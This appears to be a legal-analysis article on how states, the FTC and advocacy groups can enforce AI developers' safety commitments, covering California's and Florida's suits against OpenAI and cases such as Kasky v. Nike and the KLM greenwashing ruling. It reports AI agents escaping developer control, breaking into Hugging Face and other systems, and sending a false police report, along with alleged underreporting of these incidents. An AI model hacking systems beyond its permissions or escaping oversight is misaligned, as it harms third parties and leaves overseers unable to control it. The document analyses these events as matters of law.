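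Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Breaking an unpublished policy does not by itself deceive anyone, since the public never relied on it. But a breach could be useful evidence that OpenAI's staff knew which precautions were adequate, and it could contradict any public statement that the company followed its own procedures.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The gap could be a deceptive omission, depending on how OpenAI presented the 27. Presenting them as a full list would be more misleading than presenting them as a selection of examples. The total also doesn't indicate how severe the incidents were.

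Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. His office served an investigative subpoena on September 30, and he sued less than seven weeks later. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications, and refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. The state's inquiries apparently brought the figure of 80 incidents to light, but Bonta went to court without the records he considers most important. He can now seek them as evidence in the lawsuit.

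### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort since the attack to understand and address misaligned activity by its models. He told Boone that this included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards. In The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), he objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

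Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which summarizes reports by the BBC and the Guardian, adds that Pusateri described most known incidents as low-severity, with little or no impact. OpenAI also said it had been responsive to the attorney general's office, which contradicts Bonta's account.

OpenAI's objection that it has been singled out has some factual basis. Anthropic, Meta and Google have acknowledged similar attacks by their models, and the FTC is investigating several AI labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over risks to consumers' digital security. But the objection does not rebut a charge of deception, which depends on what each company told the public. A rival that had a similar accident but had never claimed constant oversight would be in a different legal position.

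As of November 17, Bot Mutiny had found no report of a ruling or of a formal response by OpenAI in court, and the state's claims remain allegations.

### Whether the suit relies on SB 53

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and a plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, a test similar to the FTC's. Under the unlawful branch, a violation of almost any other statute can also violate the UCL.

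It is unclear whether Bonta is borrowing SB 53 in this way. The complaint's caption cites only the UCL and the state's public nuisance law, but lawyers need not list borrowed statutes there. Xinhua, Boone and The Straits Times do not mention SB 53 in their accounts of the claims. Xinhua lists the penalties the state wants, and SB 53's own penalty is not among them. This suggests that Bonta has not sued directly under SB 53, though he could still be using its duties to support the UCL claim.

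If the state has borrowed SB 53, it could win by proving that OpenAI departed from its framework, without showing that anyone was likely to be misled. It could also ask the court to order OpenAI to follow the framework, whereas SB 53 itself provides only a penalty. The court might then have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework or OpenAI's separate compliance document counts as its framework, which would also matter to every other developer with two such documents.

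Leaving SB 53 out would make tactical sense. SB 53's rule on false statements covers only subjects such as catastrophic risk and exempts statements made in good faith, while the UCL's fraudulent branch has neither limit. OpenAI might argue that the state cannot use a general law to avoid an exemption that the legislature wrote into a specific one. This argument would probably fail. California courts refuse to apply the UCL to conduct that another statute expressly permits, but SB 53 only exempts good-faith statements from its own prohibition, and it preserves remedies under existing law.

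### Penalties and orders under the UCL

Besides the attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can enforce the UCL. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property, and they cannot collect penalties.

Bonta wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, repayment of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations. The size of the penalty depends mainly on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each misleading communication to each customer, the maximum could reach billions of dollars.

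California courts have accepted large violation counts before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation and counted each communication, such as a brochure, as a violation. Violations would be harder to count for a specification that any customer can read online, since the state would need to estimate how many Californians saw it.

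The court can also order OpenAI to stop the unlawful practices. For commitments about safety, such an order may be more valuable than the money. A judge could require OpenAI to correct its public statements, and perhaps to maintain particular safeguards or accept outside checks. The order would be hard to draft, because test environments and models change every few months and a judge has no special expertise in either.

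### Public nuisance

The nuisance claim has a different basis. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the use of a road or freedom from pollution. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. He wants the court to order OpenAI to abate the nuisance by removing the danger.

The nuisance claim does not require a published commitment, though OpenAI's statements would be evidence that the company understood the risk. The claim protects people like the stranger in the running example, whether or not they relied on anything the developer said. It therefore helps victims who were not customers, for whom the deception claim does little.

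Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond its traditional uses. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies eventually settled for $305 million. In 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids because it considered nuisance law unsuited to the sale of products. California's precedent is more favorable to Bonta, and he is challenging how OpenAI conducts experiments, not a product it sold. He still has to show that a series of past incidents amounts to a continuing danger to the public.

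### Florida's suit and the statements it uses

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, also sued Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns harm to ChatGPT users and to their victims, including suicides, shootings and children's dependence on the chatbot. Four of its ten counts come under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the others include negligence, defective design, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

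Florida's test for deception closely resembles the FTC's. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per willful violation, four times California's. A violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

Uthmeier relies on several published statements about safety, of very different strength:

- OpenAI wrote that safety is "core to our mission". He cites this in the deception count, but it is close to textbook puffery. To make it actionable, he would need to tie it to something more specific that consumers would have understood it to mean.

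- OpenAI posted on LinkedIn that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". This is a claim about a product, addressed to parents, and forms the basis of the fraud count. "Helps" gives OpenAI some room, but "by default" implies that protections operate without a parent setting them up. Uthmeier alleges that the free version had no age verification, and that parents received alerts only after linking accounts, and then only in limited situations.

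- OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control highly capable AI. Uthmeier alleges that the team received 1% to 2%. No other statement in the complaint is so easy to measure. But the pledge, as OpenAI announced it in 2023, covered 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be spent over four years, so the percentages may not be comparable. It is also doubtful that many people subscribed to ChatGPT because of it.

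- The Preparedness Framework, according to Uthmeier, required extensive evaluation by experts and outside auditors for high-risk systems. He alleges that OpenAI compressed months of testing for its GPT-4o model into one week in order to launch a day before Google released a competing model. This supports his claim that OpenAI falsely represented its safety testing as adequate.

Uthmeier mentions the pledge of computing power and the framework in the factual background, but not in his list of deceptive statements. He cites the Model Spec only to show that the OpenAI Foundation, which he says publishes it, is involved enough with ChatGPT to be sued in Florida. He therefore makes almost no use of the document with the most detailed commitments about the model's behavior. Advertising is easier to challenge because it is short and consumers plainly see it.

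The two suits also show how consumer law favors commitments about products. Florida can point to parents who may have trusted a claim about the chatbot their children used, while California has to explain why consumers would care about OpenAI's internal tests. According to Boone, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users by the time California filed. Bot Mutiny reports that California's suit was apparently the first by a state over the Hugging Face attack.

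### The FTC's proposal on undisclosed objectives

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI outputs that serve objectives the developer has not disclosed. The legal theory behind such a policy is deception by omission. Someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a mortgage reasonably assumes it is designed to give a useful answer. If the developer has trained it to favor a lender that pays for referrals, or to put some other aim ahead of accuracy, the user would want to know.

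Applied to AI developers generally, this theory would make published specifications more important. A developer that openly described its model's objectives would have a defense unavailable to one that did not, which would partly offset the usual incentive to publish as little as possible. Publication would not always be enough, since the FTC has long held that fine print cannot cure a misleading overall impression, and few consumers read a long specification. The FTC could also compare a developer's training instructions with its published objectives to see whether they differed.

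The main objection is that the policy could interfere with free speech. Developers decide how their models discuss abortion, race or elections, and these decisions resemble the editorial choices that the First Amendment protects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the government may not regulate social media companies' choices about content to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. Officials who could punish "undisclosed objectives" might use that power against companies whose models' politics they dislike, since a hostile regulator could describe almost any value that a developer builds into a model as an undisclosed objective.

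This objection is persuasive against a broad policy but weaker when the FTC enforces a developer's own factual claims. The First Amendment does not protect false advertising. If a company advertises that its model never favors sponsors but secretly trains it to favor them, the FTC can act without deciding which answers are politically neutral. Courts have also not decided whether a model's outputs count as the developer's speech.

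The proposal is not binding. Even a final policy statement would only explain how the FTC intends to apply Section 5. Courts could reject the FTC's interpretation, and a later commission could withdraw the statement.

### Political control over which promises matter

The proposal illustrates a broader concern that public enforcement lets officials choose which commitments to enforce. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the FTC to explain when state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs" conflict with the federal ban on deception. An administration worried about political bias in AI will look for broken promises of objectivity, while one worried about catastrophic risk would look at safety frameworks.

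The FTC has already reversed itself on AI for political reasons. In 2024 it imposed an order on Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, over the dissent of two Republican commissioners. A year later, with the statute unchanged, the commission was under Republican control and set the order aside, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The FTC's structure now offers less protection against such reversals, because Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025 and the Supreme Court let one of the dismissals take effect while it considered a challenge.

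State enforcement is a partial remedy. Bonta, a Democrat, and Uthmeier, a Republican, have sued the same company over different failures. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who joined the August letter, is also a Republican. When many officials can sue, a developer cannot avoid enforcement by winning over one of them. But it may face inconsistent demands from different states, which is the industry's main argument for federal preemption.

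Having many enforcers does not help if none of them considers a commitment important. Attorneys general are mostly elected and have limited staff, so they tend to choose cases with identifiable victims or heavy publicity. Bonta took no public action on the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, when the alleged breach was a missing safeguard and nobody had been hurt. He sued four months after OpenAI's agents broke into another company. Although the attorney general can legally act as soon as a developer's statement becomes misleading, in practice a developer that breaks a commitment without causing a visible accident has much less to fear from him.

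## Advocacy groups: the 2026 suit against five AI developers

In California, some advocacy groups can sue without waiting for an official. On November 12, 2026, four days before Bonta sued OpenAI, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop five developers from building more capable models. They sued under the same statute as Bonta, the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), but as private plaintiffs they must first show that they lost money or property because of the developers' conduct.

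### What the groups allege and want

The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, all of which work on tech accountability, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI (its foundation and its business) and two SpaceX companies that develop AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case for them.

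Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful. The first three are deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. The fourth is developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks) or superintelligence. The fifth is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or build more capable successors. The groups also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance.

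The four nonprofits want an order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one it had on the day they sued, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*. The order would also prohibit AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI.

To establish standing, the groups claim they had to divert resources from other planned work to address the harms each company's models threaten (ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026)). Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. As of November 13, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling, and no defendant had filed a response.

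### Warnings used as admissions

None of the five practices breaks a published commitment. The groups rely mainly on what the companies and their leaders have said about the dangers of AI. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as estimating a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also quotes Elon Musk on "civilization destruction" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The groups agree with these warnings, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

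The nonprofits' case depends on the companies' warnings being true. That makes it nearly the reverse of a deception case like Bonta's, which alleges that OpenAI's reassurances were false.

A plaintiff can generally use an opponent's own statements as evidence against it, but these statements vary in value. The groups quote Sam Altman as predicting in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". He said this before OpenAI existed, so it is hard to treat as an admission by the company. Amodei's 25% figure concerns AI's whole future and doesn't show that any particular model is dangerous. In a stock market filing that week, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover. This is stronger evidence because the company made the statement formally and about its own business. However, companies have to disclose risks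 to investors, and their lawyers tend to describe those risks broadly.

The incidents the groups describe are better evidence than the predictions. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the groups allege that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

The groups also allege that the companies know their systems "do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions". OpenAI and Anthropic say much the same in their model specifications. That caveat helps them defend against a claim of deception, but it also helps a plaintiff prove that a developer kept deploying a product it knew it could not fully control.

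If a court halted a company's work because its executives had been frank about the risks, other executives would have good reason to say less. The First Amendment does not prevent a court from relying on such warnings, since the US Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that courts may use a person's speech as evidence. Securities law and SB 53 would still compel some disclosure, though probably in more guarded language.

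### When anyone could sue: Kasky v. Nike

An advocacy group could also use the UCL to challenge a broken commitment. Until 2004, it would not have needed to show any loss, because anyone could sue under the statute on behalf of the general public.

Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued Nike in 1998. Critics had accused Nike's suppliers in Asia of underpaying workers and exposing them to dangerous conditions. Nike had responded with press releases and with letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. Kasky alleged that some of these statements were false. He claimed no loss of his own, according to a brief by the ACLU, but wanted Nike to give up the money it had earned in California through the alleged deception.

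Nike argued that the First Amendment fully protected its statements because they were part of a public debate. Governments have much more freedom to regulate commercial speech, such as advertising, and may ban it if it is false or misleading. The trial and appeal courts sided with Nike, as the law firm Proskauer reported in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc., 27 Cal. 4th 939 (2002)* (2002).

In *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002), the California Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by four votes to three. The majority held that Nike's statements were commercial speech because Nike, a business, had made factual claims about its own operations to potential customers in order to promote sales. It added that Nike could readily check whether the claims were true. The court did not decide whether Nike had lied, because at that stage it had to assume that Kasky's allegations were correct.

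The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, heard argument, and then dismissed the case in June 2003 without deciding it. Nike settled that September, before any court had ruled on whether its statements were false, and agreed to spend $1.5 million on programs to improve factory conditions.

In FindLaw's *California’s “Creeping Commercial Speech”*, a critic objected that a plaintiff with no damages could now suppress a company's defense of its labor practices. Some evidence supports this concern. Nike withheld its 2002 corporate responsibility report, citing the case. In 2005 it resumed reporting and published a list of its supplier factories, but by then California voters had ended lawsuits like Kasky's.

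The speech ruling still stands after that change and covers some of what AI developers publish. For example, OpenAI's statement that it uses automated monitoring is a factual claim about its own operations that it can easily check. OpenAI could argue that it publishes the Model Spec to inform researchers and policymakers, not to sell anything, but it also names users and developers as intended readers, and many of them are paying customers. The executives' warnings about catastrophe are less like advertising because they are mostly opinions on a public question.

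### Proposition 64 and what counts as a loss

The old rule was easy to abuse. In the early 2000s, the Trevor Law Group, a Beverly Hills firm, sued thousands of small businesses, mainly auto repair shops and restaurants, over minor violations and pressed them to settle. Its client was a supposed consumer group that the firm's lawyers had set up.

Since voters approved Proposition 64 in November 2004, a private plaintiff has had to show an injury and a loss of money or property "as a result of" the unfair practice. The change did not affect the attorney general or other public prosecutors. Kasky could not bring his case today unless, for example, he had bought Nike shoes because he believed what the company said about its factories.

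In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that such a purchase is enough. Kwikset had labeled its locks "Made in U.S.A." although they contained foreign parts. The company argued that buyers had lost nothing because the locks worked. The court disagreed because buyers who would not have bought the locks without the label had spent money they would otherwise have kept.

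This makes *Kwikset* useful to AI customers. In the running example, someone who subscribed because the developer said the agent "will ask before any irreversible action" could sue even if the agent never deleted anything. Someone who subscribed without seeing that statement probably could not, and neither could someone who used a free version.

An advocacy group has rarely bought the product in reliance on the company's claims, so it needs another kind of loss to have standing. Its members' losses don't count, because the California Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that an association must have suffered a loss of its own.

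In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.*, Evans (2023) accepted for a unanimous court that staff time diverted to respond to a health insurer's policy can be a loss of money or property. Aetna's policy restricted doctors from referring patients outside its network. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy, including by advising members.

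At the Lectern's *Justice Evans’s first opinion for the court broadens UCL standing* (2023) quotes the test, which has three parts:

1. The organization must have a "bona fide, preexisting mission".

2. It must have incurred costs in responding to a practice that it believed was unfair competition and that threatened this mission.

3. Those costs must be independent of suing under the UCL or preparing to sue.

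The court held that the evidence of the association's standing was strong enough to need a trial, according to Mealey's *California High Court Resurrects Medical Group's UCL Suit Against Insurer* (2023). It did not finally decide that the association had standing.

Lawyers who defend businesses were alarmed. Ball, Billeci and Vogt of Jones Day predicted a "seismic shift" in UCL litigation. An analysis on JD Supra raised the question of whether an organization could now sue simply because it chose to divert resources. The concern is reasonable, since an organization controls its own spending and could in principle use it to gain standing. The US Supreme Court rejected that approach for federal cases in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), holding that groups opposed to an abortion drug could not create standing by spending money to oppose it. The four nonprofits therefore had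 good reason to file in state court.

### Whether the four groups qualify

Public Citizen seems to have the strongest claim to standing of the four plaintiffs. Ralph Nader founded it in 1971, long before any of these companies existed, and it works on subjects ranging from drug safety to campaign finance. If it moved staff from those subjects to respond to AI incidents, it could easily show what work it gave up.

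Heat Initiative campaigns to protect children online. Its work on chatbots fits that mission well, but it may have more trouble explaining how recursive self-improvement or attacks on other companies' servers threaten that mission. The Alliance for Secure AI's mission fits the case closely, but the group launched in 2025 to warn about advanced AI, so the companies will ask what it diverted its staff from. It could answer that emergencies such as the Hugging Face attack displaced its other AI projects. The Irreplaceable Education Fund will also need to show what it was doing beforehand and what it had to postpone.

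All four must also connect their costs to particular defendants. If a group spent hours responding to an attack by OpenAI's agents, Meta did not obviously cause that loss. The groups claim they responded to threatened harms from each company's models, but they will need records of who did what and when to prove it.

Research for the lawsuit won't count toward standing. Midpage's *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of Cal., Inc.* lists an earlier ruling, *Two Jinn v. Government Payment Service* (2015), in which an appeals court refused standing to a plaintiff whose costs came from gathering evidence for litigation. If the groups' staff spent months collecting executives' quotations for the complaint, the companies will argue that this work doesn't count either. Public guides, advice to parents or briefings for local governments would be much safer examples of work that does.

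At least one group will probably get past an early challenge, because the judge must at first assume that its factual allegations are true, and one group is enough to keep the case going. A modest loss can support a request for a broad order. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a private plaintiff who has lost money may seek an injunction to protect the general public.

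### Asking a judge to freeze development

The groups' bigger difficulty is showing that the law allows the order they want. Hetzscholdt thinks they have strong evidence that advanced AI has real safety and control problems but will find it considerably harder to justify this injunction. He also argues that they tend to treat not fully understanding AI as being unable to control it. Engineers cannot predict everything about an aircraft either, and regulators manage that risk without banning flight. The comparison is limited, because regulators must certify an airliner before it carries passengers, and no regulator certifies frontier models this way.

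In California, a private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it has harmed that person in a special way. The groups may be trying to avoid this requirement by presenting nuisance as an unlawful business practice under the UCL, but a judge might not allow it.

The companies can also point out that California's legislature recently considered the dangers of frontier AI and chose in SB 53 to require safety frameworks rather than halt development. California judges can decline to issue a UCL order that would require them to settle complex economic policy. An appeals court did so in *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), which concerned how health insurers pay medical groups. A freeze on frontier AI raises much larger policy questions. Even before the groups sued, lawyers had doubted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* that anyone could sue to prevent an AI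 catastrophe.

A freeze would be hard to enforce too. Models improve unevenly, so a judge would have to decide whether a model that writes better software but gives worse medical advice is "more capable". The order would also leave competitors that are not defendants, including Chinese companies, free to continue.

States have made similar requests. In September, Florida asked the judge in its own case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and Claims Journal reports that the motion is still pending. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Judges are no better equipped to set AI policy when an attorney general asks them to, though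 an attorney general can at least claim some democratic authority for the request.

### A narrower suit over a broken commitment

*Aetna* could matter more in a less ambitious case, such as one based on the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's mission is to monitor safety frameworks, and it spent staff time on OpenAI's. If it did that work to inform the public rather than to prepare a lawsuit, it might have standing under the UCL.

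The Midas Project would then have to persuade a judge that a breach of SB 53 counts as an "unlawful" practice in a private suit under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) helps the group, because the California Supreme Court let customers base a UCL claim on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed the private right to sue under it. OpenAI would reply that California's legislature deliberately left enforcement of SB 53 to the attorney general. The Midas Project has a respectable argument, since the attorney general's exclusive power covers only the penalty, but no court appears to have decided the point.

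A false statement in a model specification would be harder for an advocacy group to challenge. Private plaintiffs who bring a UCL claim based on a misrepresentation generally have to show that they relied on it, but advocacy groups often investigate statements because they doubt them. *Aetna* concerned an unlawful policy rather than a misrepresentation. In the running example, a group that spent the ten days warning people about the agent would have spent resources but probably wouldn't have relied on the sentence, whereas a customer who bought the agent because of the sentence would have spent money and relied on it.

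### Whether advocacy groups should have this power

The best argument for letting advocacy groups sue is that they do not need a politician's permission. An attorney general may have many reasons to leave a powerful local industry alone. Specialist groups may also understand a safety framework better than a general consumer-protection office, and they can act before anyone is hurt. They are not always more selective than officials, either. OpenAI complained that Bonta had singled it out, whereas the nonprofits sued five developers at once.

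But nobody elected these groups, and their donors may care about some commitments much more than others. Voters can remove an attorney general who brings foolish cases or settles good ones for too little, but they have no such control over Public Citizen. Private plaintiffs can also make conflicting demands on developers. Bot Mutiny notes a separate lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development, while the nonprofits are suing the same companies for not stopping.

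The UCL already limits the potential for abuse. Private plaintiffs cannot collect penalties or damages, and an advocacy group cannot recover the staff time that gave it standing, because the statute returns only money that the defendant took. Lawyers can still earn fees by winning, but their financial incentive to sue is far smaller than under Illinois's biometric law. The requirement of a preexisting mission should also exclude groups that lawyers create in order to sue, as the Trevor Law Group did.

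With those limits, standing for established groups seems worthwhile when they want a court to hold a developer to its own rule. The judge would have to interpret a document and examine what the company did, which is ordinary judicial work. The suit against the five developers asks for much more, and if it fails, it should fail because of the order requested, not because of who the plaintiffs are. It would be unfortunate if a judge narrowed *Aetna* to avoid ruling on a freeze, because that would also shut out groups with a modest claim about a broken commitment.

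## Consumer associations in Europe: the judgment on KLM's climate claims

In much of Europe, a nonprofit can challenge a company's public statements in court without showing that it lost money or diverted staff. In July 2022, for example, the Dutch foundation Fossielvrij ("fossil-free") sued the airline KLM over its climate advertising. In March 2024 a court in Amsterdam found most of the disputed statements misleading. Like AI developers' specifications, KLM's advertising mixed facts, promises and ambitions, and the court was much stricter about vague ambitions than American courts tend to be.

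### Why the court heard Fossielvrij

Fossielvrij campaigns against the coal, oil and gas industries. In May 2022 it and ClientEarth, an environmental law group, wrote to KLM demanding that the airline withdraw and correct its claims. Talks failed, and Fossielvrij sued under a Dutch collective action law that took effect in 2020.

The district court admitted the case in an interim ruling, Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis van 7 juni 2023* (2023). Under Dutch law, a foundation can sue to protect other people's interests if its founding rules cover those interests and it is sufficiently representative. It must also try to settle first, though two weeks' notice is enough. A court can waive several other requirements when a group sues for an idealistic purpose and has little money at stake, but the group then cannot claim damages.

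KLM objected that Fossielvrij had no reputation for representing misled consumers and had not shown that all Dutch people accepted it as their representative. The court replied that not everyone had to accept it. Nobody can list everyone whom a general-interest case like this one protects, so the group only had to speak for them adequately. Fossielvrij had joined an earlier climate case against Shell, helped organize a climate march and won the support of groups such as Greenpeace.

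Fossielvrij's statutes also listed combating misleading environmental claims among its activities. The version the court quoted had taken effect only 13 days before the suit, but the court did not treat this as a problem. In California, where an advocacy group needs a preexisting mission, KLM's lawyers would probably have emphasized that date more.

ClientEarth's *Landmark greenwashing lawsuit against KLM airline granted court permission* (2023) describes the ruling as the first to let an environmental nonprofit bring such a claim under the new law. An AI safety group could try the same approach, even against an American developer. The claim would need a link to the Netherlands, which exists if most of the people the group protects live there, and the group would also have to establish that Dutch courts have jurisdiction over the company.

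### Fifteen misleading statements

Fossielvrij challenged 19 statements, and the District Court of Amsterdam's *Judgment of 20 March 2024* (2024) found 15 of them misleading. The court applied the Dutch version of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. That law's test resembles the FTC's, but in the Netherlands the company has to prove that its factual claims are correct. This rule would help anyone suing an AI developer, because the developer usually holds the test results.

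One of the 15 statements was about a commitment. KLM wrote on its website that it was "taking the lead in creating a more sustainable future for aviation" and had committed itself to the goals of the Paris climate agreement. The court held that readers would take this to mean that KLM had aligned its targets with the agreement and could meet them. KLM had not backed this up with anything concrete and measurable, and had not explained how customers who "joined" it would contribute.

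KLM's announcement of the first passenger flight on synthetic kerosene was literally true, but the court also found it misleading. KLM had called the flight an important milestone and a major step toward sustainable aviation. At the hearing, it explained that the flight had been an experiment, that no others had followed and that it had none planned. The court reasoned that readers could not have known this. A developer might run a similar risk if it publicized an outside safety test of one model as a milestone when it had no plans to test later models in the same way.

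Of the four statements that survived, one was a chart of falling emissions, which Fossielvrij had not shown to be wrong. Two made no real claim about KLM or its products. The last addressed business customers, whom the consumer rules do not protect. That limit matters for AI agents because companies buy many of them. If the customer in the running example is a business, these rules do not cover its own losses.

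KLM argued that readers would recognize its ambitions as ambitions, and noted that it repeatedly acknowledged that aviation today is far from sustainable. But in one video, KLM stated quite firmly that it and its customers were moving toward a more sustainable future. The court held that neither the acknowledgment nor further details elsewhere on the website made up for the video's vagueness.

American law often excuses vague praise as puffery, but the vagueness of KLM's statements was part of what made them unlawful. OpenAI's caveat that its models do not yet follow the Model Spec perfectly might therefore protect it less in a Dutch court than in an American one. However, the court relied on European Commission guidance about environmental claims, which warns against words such as "sustainable" and "responsible". It also found that consumers are now sensitive to such claims. A claimant in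 an AI case would have no such guidance to cite and would have to show that consumers care similarly about safety claims.

### What the court ordered

Fossielvrij won a declaration that the 15 statements were unlawful, and KLM had to pay €18,211.53 in costs. The court refused everything else Fossielvrij had asked for, including a ban on the statements with a penalty of €100,000 per violation, corrections, and a warning to customers about the climate impact of flying.

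The court refused to ban the 15 statements because KLM had already stopped using them and the court saw no sign that it would use them again. The court also refused to ban "similar" statements because nobody could tell in advance which ones the ban would cover. Such a ban might have led KLM to say less than the law allowed, which the court considered a disproportionate limit on free speech. An AI developer that rewrites its specification after ten days, as in the running example, could likewise oppose an injunction by arguing that it no longer uses the old wording.

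The lawsuit may still have influenced KLM before the judgment. A Fossielvrij campaigner quoted by ClientEarth said KLM dropped its "Fly Responsibly" campaign because of the threat of the suit. KLM said it still considered the advertisements lawful but had decided to be on the safe side.

Neither side appears to have appealed, and Peters & Peters' *Dutch court rules KLM breached consumer laws with misleading environmental claims* lists the case as closed. In October 2025, a Paris court reached a similar conclusion about TotalEnergies. Three environmental groups had challenged its statements about its ambition to help achieve carbon neutrality by 2050. The statements were still on TotalEnergies' website, so the court ordered the company to remove them and link to the judgment.

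The EU has since tightened its rules on climate promises. A company that advertises its future environmental performance now needs a detailed public plan with measurable, time-bound targets, and an independent expert must check its progress regularly. According to the European Commission, these amendments have applied since September 27, 2026. They do not cover promises about AI safety, but they would be a good model for rules that do. Developers could still publish ambitions if they explained how they would achieve them and let someone check their progress.

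### Who may sue in other EU countries

Fossielvrij relied on Dutch law, which is unusually open to lawsuits by campaign groups. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020), usually called the Representative Actions Directive, sets a minimum for every member state. Each country must let the "qualified entities" it designates, mainly consumer organizations and public bodies, sue companies that harm consumers' collective interests by breaking any of a long list of EU laws, including the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive.

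A qualified entity seeking an injunction does not have to show that any consumer lost anything, that the company acted intentionally or carelessly, or that any consumer asked it to sue. It can sue even if the company has already stopped the practice, although the KLM case shows that it may then obtain little. It can also seek compensation, repairs or refunds for consumers.

To sue in another member state, a private organization must meet six conditions. It must:

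- have worked publicly to protect consumers for at least 12 months
- have a legitimate interest, shown by its statutes, in protecting consumers
- be nonprofit
- be solvent
- be independent of businesses with a financial interest in the lawsuit
- publish information about its funding and structure.

Countries may set different conditions for groups that sue only in their own country. An outsider cannot fund a claim for compensation against one of its competitors. This would stop an AI developer from paying a consumer group to seek compensation from a competing developer.

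In California, an advocacy group's standing depends on what it spent, while the European rules are mainly about the group's purpose, independence and funding. The European approach seems better because a group's spending is weak evidence of whether it will represent the public well, and an official can check its independence and funding before any dispute starts. However, a government may be slow to designate a group that annoys a favored industry, and established consumer organizations may know little about frontier AI. A specialist such as the Midas Project, if it were European, might struggle to show that its purpose was to protect consumers.

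### Breaking a code of conduct

KLM lost under the general ban on misleading statements. Article 6(2)(b) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, formally the European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005), deals specifically with broken commitments. It treats a breach as misleading if four conditions are met:

1. The commitment is in a code of conduct that the company has undertaken to follow.

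2. The commitment is "not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified".

3. The company indicates in its dealings with consumers, such as its marketing, that the code binds it.

4. The breach is likely to cause an average consumer to make a decision that he or she would not otherwise have made.

A claimant does not have to prove that the company was insincere when it made the commitment, so the rule suits promises that a developer made sincerely and later broke.

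OpenAI's promise in the Model Spec never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity meets most of these conditions fairly well. "Never" is firm, unlike the "should" in most of the Spec. A court could verify compliance by examining the system messages, though intent would be harder to prove. OpenAI calls the promise a public commitment, but a claimant would have a stronger case with a product page or advertisement that told consumers about it. Someone who uses ChatGPT to follow an election could well choose another chatbot if they learned that OpenAI had broken this promise.

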